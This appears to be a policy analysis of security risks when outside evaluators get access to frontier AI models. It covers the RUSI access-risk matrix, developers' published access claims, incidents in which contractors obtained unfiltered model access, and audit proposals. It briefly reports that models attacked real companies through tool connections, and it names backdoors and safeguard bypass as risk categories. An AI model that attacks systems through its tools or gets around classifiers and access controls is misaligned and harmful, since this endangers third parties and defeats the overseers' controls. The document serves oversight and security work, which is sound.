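Hurel and colleagues base their account on a June 2023 letter to Zuckerberg from US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. The senators complained that Meta had released LLaMA without restricting access to the underlying data, software and model. The paper labels the leak accidental exposure because Meta did not mean to publish the weights, but whoever put the file on BitTorrent probably did so deliberately.

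Approval and a contract could not have recovered the file. A clause requiring researchers to delete their copies binds only those who signed it.

The LLaMA leak shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model. It provides little evidence about how much damage a modern leak would do, because the leak would have been worse if LLaMA had had the abilities of a 2026 model.

### RUSI's risk categories and matrix

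The study by Hurel and her co-authors for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), published in May 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to map these risks. It has seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or through distillation.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
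- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model.
- **Accidental exposure:** sensitive material gets out through error or weak protection.
- **Credential compromise:** someone uses a tester's stolen login.
- **Access persistence:** a tester's access outlasts the job, and someone exploits it.

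Weaponisation, meaning the use of a model to cause real harm, can result from the other categories. The categories also overlap. For instance, the Mythos Preview case might count as credential compromise if the contractor's login was misused, though Bloomberg reported that the login's holder was a member of the group and that nobody had stolen it.

The paper's example of access persistence is weak. It cites an Anthropic contractor that left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in a publicly accessible folder. No evidence suggests that anyone misused the folder, and the case doesn't involve a tester's login that stayed active after it was no longer needed.

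The access–risk matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are the ratings for five of the matrix's eight columns, with a dash where the paper gives none:

| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
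|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, to read | High | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, to change | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and outside connections | – | – | – | – | High |
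| Servers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The paper concludes that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest access overall, and that prompting and evaluation data are among the least risky. It treats managing and cancelling credentials as essential in any evaluation, because stolen and forgotten logins make almost every other risk worse.

The matrix gives the row for tools and outside connections no rating for weaponisation, but disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that models had attacked real companies through those connections. An evaluator who relied on the matrix alone would have had little warning of these failures. The paper was published two months before the first disclosures, and although it mentions misbehaving models, it concentrates on risks that people create or amplify.

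### Which side is responsible for the controls

The paper groups its controls into technical, procedural and contractual measures for each risk, and assigns each group to the developer or to both sides jointly. Of the 21 groups, eight belong to the developer and 13 are joint. None belongs to the evaluator alone. The main controls on access divide as follows:

| Control | Developer | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
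| Time limits | Logins that expire automatically | End dates in the contract |
| Least privilege | Accounts that allow only what the test needs | – |
| Revocation | – | Checklists for ending access, a search for dormant accounts |
| Logging | – | Records of each session and their review, monitoring for unusual activity |

Other joint measures include duties to report breaches and to destroy data, and a check of the evaluator's security before it gets access. The developer is responsible for hardware keys and multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

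Giving the developer most of the technical work makes sense when it runs the server that hosts the model. Joint responsibility is harder to apply. When someone leaves the evaluator's staff, the evaluator knows first but may need the developer to cancel that person's key. If their agreement doesn't specify who tells whom, and by when, each may assume the other has dealt with it. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over internet access was a failure of this kind.

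A developer also can't configure a network it doesn't run, so an evaluator that uses its own environment has to do most of the sandbox checks that Anthropic now requires. The paper has no column for these checks. Its list of controls also has no row for model manipulation, even though the paper describes the ability to change a model as the most dangerous kind of access.

The ratings are expert judgement. The authors heard from 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in individual consultations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. The authors call the ratings indicative and want to revise them as evidence from real evaluations accumulates.

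Google supported the study and is itself a developer that decides how much access evaluators get. But the results don't obviously favour Google, because the paper assigns more work to the developer than to the evaluator and argues for making access more secure rather than reducing it.

The study also leaves out government testers. Its advice on expiring logins and session records would suit them just as well, but some of the contractual terms would be harder to apply to them. A company can require a private evaluator to pass a security check and destroy its data. It has less leverage over a government agency, which may have its own record-keeping rules and may not let a company inspect a classified network.

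## Whether developers' access claims count evaluators

Developers publish statements about who can reach their models, called access claims here, mostly in safety frameworks, risk reports and system cards. Most of these claims don't cover everyone with access, a group that can include safety institutes and contracted evaluators. They typically cover access to the weights and leave out people who can only send prompts.

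### A count with invented numbers

Suppose 40 of a developer's employees can read the weights of an unreleased model, and 60 people at outside testing organisations can query an unfiltered version through an API. All numbers in this example are invented.

The developer announces that "40 people have access to the weights". This is true, but it omits the 60 testers. If nobody belongs to both groups, 100 people can copy the model or use it without safeguards.

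The developer then places one copy on a government network, where six administrators can read the machine's memory. Now 46 people can reach the weights, so the announcement is false unless the developer limits the claim to its own systems.

| Statement | Before the government copy | After the government copy |
|---|---|---|
| "40 people have access to the weights" | True | False, because 46 do |
| "40 people have access to the weights on our own systems" | True | True |
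| "40 people have access to the model" | False if "access" includes use | False |
| "100 people can copy the model or use it unfiltered" | True | False, because at least 106 can |

The number also depends on when the developer counts and whether it counts people or accounts. If employees must request access and it expires after a few hours, perhaps three people have it on a given afternoon, although 40 could request it. If the 60 testers share 12 API keys, the developer's list may show 12 accounts and no names.

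The number of people with access may also differ between versions of a model. For example, a different group of employees may be able to read the weights of a helpful-only version. A developer that counted only people with access to the final checkpoint could truthfully report 40 even if more people had access to an earlier one.

### Anthropic's promise of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4, contains the most detailed early claim. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was Anthropic's name for stronger protections on models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons such as biological ones. One part protected the model's weights against theft, and the other was meant to prevent misuse of the running model.

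To reach the weights, an employee had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expired automatically. This claim concerned employees' access to the weights, so it didn't cover an outside tester with an API account.

The rules on misuse would have covered such a tester. They allowed Anthropic to give "trusted users" a version with reduced safeguards if it had other controls in place, such as vetting and monitoring. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it vetted these users by hand, looking at whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information.

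Anthropic described them as users whose legitimate business needs required a model without the classifiers' restrictions. It didn't say how many there were or mention safety institutes in that description. In its October 2024 plans, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the company had listed safety testing as a reason to adjust safeguards, so evaluators may well have been among these users.

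Anthropic's 2025 promise also covered partners that hosted its models. Anthropic required them to have equivalent security, including controls on who could approve access. An evaluator that held a copy of the weights would presumably have had to meet the same requirement.

### What replaced it

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but allows the specific measures to change. Anthropic gives updates on them in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, so anyone who wants to know who can access the weights has to follow a series of long reports.

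In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described ten security controls. A second employee still had to approve requests for access to weights. Only approved devices managed by Anthropic could log in to systems containing the weights, and technical controls prevented anyone from saving the weights outside the company's security perimeter.

Taken literally, the rule on devices would prevent an evaluator from keeping a working copy of a model on its own hardware. But the same report lists Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Claude Gov users need at least a Secret clearance, and Anthropic said it did not monitor their use. Anthropic either counts those clouds as inside its perimeter or makes an exception for them, but the list of controls doesn't specify which.

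The February report also has a table of the models Anthropic serves and where they run. The main commercial models run on Anthropic's own service and on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Other rows cover Claude Gov, fine-tuned models, small models such as classifiers, and models used only inside the company.

No row in the table covers model versions for outside testers. A helpful-only version on a private endpoint isn't a commercial product, and it isn't internal-only once UK AISI can query it. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals, so it knew such versions mattered. It drew up the table to judge the risks of different kinds of model, so it wasn't necessarily hiding anything. But a reader who used the table as a list of everyone with access would miss the testers.

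The policy's wording has a similar gap. Anthropic recommends that developers show that neither "product surfaces" nor theft of weights would make people much more able to cause a catastrophe. A tester's private endpoint may not count as a product surface, and someone could misuse it without stealing weights. For more dangerous models, the policy also covers unauthorised access to models in general, which would include access through a tester's stolen login.

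### The claim that mentions evaluators

Anthropic (2026) is more direct on its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments. The 23 July 2026 version states that the company runs internal evaluations on its own infrastructure, while "external evaluations use API access". The same page names UK AISI, CAISI and METR among the company's external evaluators.

This general description is good evidence that Anthropic's evaluators normally use served versions and don't receive weights, but it doesn't rule out exceptions. It also doesn't show who administers the machine, since a model on a classified government network can be accessed through an API too.

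Anthropic also writes that "models are protected by two-party controls" and that it validates each user's access. The two-party controls could protect the weights, as in the ASL-3 report, or they could require two employees to approve each tester's account. The second reading would make this a claim about use, which would be more reassuring to anyone worried about stolen logins.

A change to the page also matters to governments with secret test questions. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) said external evaluations used "zero data retention" settings, which prevent the server from storing what testers send. By July 2026, it had added the words "when eligible". Anthropic doesn't explain the change on the page, but by then it had begun keeping traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, so testers of its most capable models may not be eligible.

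Even the verb "running" can be ambiguous. In September 2026, Anthropic referred to requirements for partners "running pre-release models without cyber safeguards", which might suggest that the partners host the weights. But under Anthropic's required practices, the test environment's only outside connection is to the model's API, so the partner runs the test while Anthropic or its cloud provider runs the model.

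### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's promise to protect model weights from theft has always excluded some attackers. On 14 May 2025, shortly before it activated ASL-3, the company widened the exclusion to cover all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Yet Claude ran in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a senior executive at one of those companies could give such a team physical access to the machines.

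Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud environments too. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the attack Habryka described was outside the policy's scope. Habryka concluded that Anthropic must be treating people at cloud companies as insiders. He had expected the term to cover 50 to 100 people, but he read the definition as covering 2,000 to 3,000.

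Karnofsky disputed that estimate. He had understood the term to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and thought fewer of them worked outside Anthropic than inside. He said he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. Habryka himself thought a theft unlikely. He put the chance at about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year.

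The dispute matters for evaluators because the phrase could include or exclude them. A tester who sends prompts uses a system that processes weights, though Anthropic surely didn't mean to call every API user a sophisticated insider. METR's team at Anthropic is a harder case because it has employee-like access. If its members can request temporary access to the relevant systems, they fall within the definition, and Anthropic's promise about theft doesn't cover theft by them. Anthropic kept both the exclusion and the definition in its February 2026 report.

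### The other five developers

Other developers' published claims are mostly shorter and also concentrate on weights. Companies revise these documents often, so the dates matter.

OpenAI wrote in June 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights. Microsoft's February 2025 framework would limit access to the weights of its most capable models to core research, safety and security teams. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework matches dangerous capabilities to levels of security against theft of the weights. In its August 2025 framework, xAI aimed to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing its model.

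Meta's February 2025 framework used the broader word "access," which Meta would limit to a core research team if an unreleased model reached the "high" risk level. Letting outside evaluators prompt such a model would break that commitment if "access" includes sending prompts, but not if it means only access to the weights.

| Developer | What the claim restricts | People or places it names |
|---|---|---|
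| Anthropic, 2026 | Weights; a separate statement covers evaluators' API use | Employees, external evaluators, cloud services |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Stored research weights | Approvers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Theft of weights | Types of attacker |
| Meta, 2025 | "Access", without a clear limit to weights or use | A core research team |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Weights of the most capable models | Research, safety and security teams |
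| xAI, 2025 | Theft of the model | Types of attacker |

Only Anthropic's statement about external evaluations mentions outside testers, and none of the claims mentions helpful-only versions. OpenAI's reference to research weights would naturally include earlier checkpoints, but Microsoft's wording leaves it unclear whether an early checkpoint counts as one of its most capable models.

System cards name testers but seldom give the number of people with logins or the date the logins ended. A reader who has both the security document and the system card may therefore still be unable to work out how many people could use the model before release.

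### Statements after an incident

Companies make the same distinction between weights and use when they describe security breaches. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations.

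That statement excludes the loss that Anthropic could not reverse. It doesn't directly address whether the intruders saw anything that would help someone use an unreleased model, such as a tester's key or the address of a private endpoint. There is no evidence that they did, but the researchers reportedly reached internal messages, which sometimes contain passwords.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* relays an account of unauthorised use of Mythos Preview from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. The incident appears to match the April case reported in the press. The users were not evaluators but a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, who had exploited a flaw to get an API key. Access remained open for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview running without classifiers that blocked biological misuse.

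Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks. All of this can be true even when outsiders have had two weeks of access to one of Anthropic's most capable models without its biological filters, so anyone who read only that no weights were taken would have a poor idea of what had happened.

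Anthropic also disclosed a larger failure on the same vendors' platforms, where 133 million contractor chats had run without the biological filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that the company hadn't noticed earlier. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

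The contractors had permission to use the models, and most were presumably doing ordinary work, but for months Anthropic didn't know that they had versions without those filters. A developer in that position can't accurately count the people with unfiltered access, though it might still accurately count those who can read the weights.

### The EU Code's register of weights

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a full count of the copies of a model's weights. Its security measures call for signatories to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights.

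Weights are "unreleased" here if the public can't download them. The weights of a chatbot that millions of people use remain unreleased, so the duty continues after launch. The duty should also apply to checkpoints and helpful-only versions. In the invented example, the government copy would need its own entry.

The Code also calls for encryption of stored weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, and a review at least every six months of who may access them. A signatory can use other measures if they achieve the same objective, so not having a register wouldn't by itself prove a breach. METR (2025) has published an example framework, based mainly on this part of the Code, that developers can copy and adapt.

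The register wouldn't include the 60 outside testers, because they don't hold the weights. The European Commission's AI Office could ask a company for its register, but the public has no right to see it. The Code's separate provisions on outside evaluators don't require a developer to add its testers to the list of people who can reach the weights.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these measures, and Meta declined to sign. Five of the six developers should therefore be keeping such a register or an equivalent. If so, they have already done much of the work needed for a fuller public count.

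### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer or modification by insiders or outsiders. Anthropic said in its post on the law that its framework covers how it protects weights.

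Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must disclose whether third parties took part in testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The law also requires developers to disclose the extent of third parties' involvement, and a list of evaluators with a summary of their work would probably be enough. It doesn't require the number of testers, the versions they used or the dates when their access ended.

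The law's definition of "deploy" also excludes making a model available to a third party mainly for evaluation. A developer can therefore give an institute a model months before launch without having to publish a transparency report then. This is sensible because otherwise developers would have to announce unreleased products whenever they wanted an outside test. The exclusion also means that nobody has to report testers' access to a model that the developer never releases.

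The incident rules also distinguish between weights and use. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A tester's stolen login would have to qualify on other grounds, such as causing catastrophic harm. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview, as Anthropic described it, would probably not have required a report.

SB 53 may still discourage misleading access claims. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that developers would face monetary penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

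In the invented example, the statement "40 people have access to the weights" would be accurate until the government had its copy. Before then, it could mislead only if the developer used it to suggest that nobody else could use the model. Afterward it would be false, but a prosecutor would have to show that the error was material, and the developer might reply that everyone understood the statement to cover only the developer's own systems.

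### Why developers prefer narrow claims

Counting only people who can reach the weights is defensible. A leak of the weights is permanent, whereas a developer can cancel a login. The number is also fairly stable, and a company can check it in its permissions system. A total that included every tester, contractor and customer with special permissions would change daily and mix people who pose very different risks.

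Naming testers can also help attackers. A criminal who knew which small firm had access to an unfiltered model, and in which week, could target that firm with a fake login page. To guard against this danger, Anthropic paid outside companies in 2025 to look for leaked API keys on black markets, particularly keys from organisations exempt from its classifiers. Its current policy also allows it to remove from Risk Reports details about the organisations it works with.

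These are good reasons not to publish names and dates in advance, but much weaker ones for leaving out numbers, especially after testing has ended. Developers already name UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research in system cards, so attackers know which organizations to target. It would hardly help them to learn that between 50 and 100 outsiders had used an unfiltered version and that all their keys had since expired.

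The argument for broader claims is that someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need the weights if a login gives her a working model without filters. In the vendor case, she would have had that access for about two weeks, and the developer's count of people with access to the weights would not have changed. A government deciding how far to trust a company's precautions needs to know about both kinds of access.

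Broader claims would also make developers count the accounts that have unfiltered access. To publish that number, a company would need a complete list of accounts with special settings, and one that had compiled such a list might have noticed sooner that millions of contractor chats lacked a classifier. This would take some staff time, and developers would occasionally have to make an embarrassing correction.

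A developer could meet both concerns by publishing separate figures for people who can read the weights, outsiders who can use a version with reduced safeguards, and copies on systems that someone else administers. It could give ranges and wait until after launch to publish them. The invented company might say, "46 people can read the weights, six of them at a government agency, and 60 outside testers can query an unfiltered version," which would reveal very little to a thief.

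### What an auditor would check

Outsiders can't verify any of these numbers from public documents. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check developers' security claims against confidential records, and they list model theft among the risks an audit should cover. They want auditors to examine the whole company, which matters here because one team may manage the weights, another the API and a third the evaluators' contracts.

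An auditor would begin with a register of every set of weights the developer has kept, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions. The register should give the location of each copy and the people who can decrypt it or administer the machine. The developer may have left something out, so the auditor would compare the register with independent records, such as storage logs and cloud bills, and ask the developer to explain anything missing from it, such as a terabyte file on an unlisted server.

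The next step is to list each endpoint, with the version it serves and the safeguards that are on, and each key, with its organisation, users, permissions and expiry date. The auditor could check that the safeguards listed as active are on by sending harmless test prompts that should trigger a classifier. Such a check on the vendors' platforms would probably have found Anthropic's missing filters much earlier.

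Traffic logs can then reveal keys that the list omits. Suppose the invented company lists 12 keys for its 60 testers, but 14 keys have sent prompts to the unfiltered endpoint. The two unlisted keys might belong to employees, or to a firm whose contract ended in the spring. Until the company can account for them, it can't claim to know that only 60 outsiders have access.

Revocation is the easiest part to test. The auditor can use a program to try every key that should have stopped working, which takes minutes. She should also compare each contract's end date with when the developer cancelled the key. If a project ended on a Friday and the key worked until the following month, the developer's current list may be correct even though its past claims were wrong.

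Deletion is harder to verify. For a transferred copy, the auditor would want logs of any earlier copying and a record of who destroyed the file or its decryption keys, when they did it and who witnessed it. If the copy was on a classified network, she may not be allowed in, and the developer may have only a letter from the agency. She should then report that the agency says the copy was deleted and that nobody outside the agency has checked.

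The results would go out of date quickly, since a developer might open an endpoint for a new tester the next day. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring settings that change often and reserving deeper reviews for things that change slowly. They also say that an assessment should lapse when its conditions change, so an audited access claim would lapse when the developer added a copy of the model or a class of user that the claim didn't cover.

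Anthropic already has a process that could include such a check. For an earlier risk report under its current policy, it planned to give some external reviewers the text it had removed from the public version and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. Reviewers could examine the register and the list of testers in the same way, then publish only the totals and whether the company's claim was accurate.
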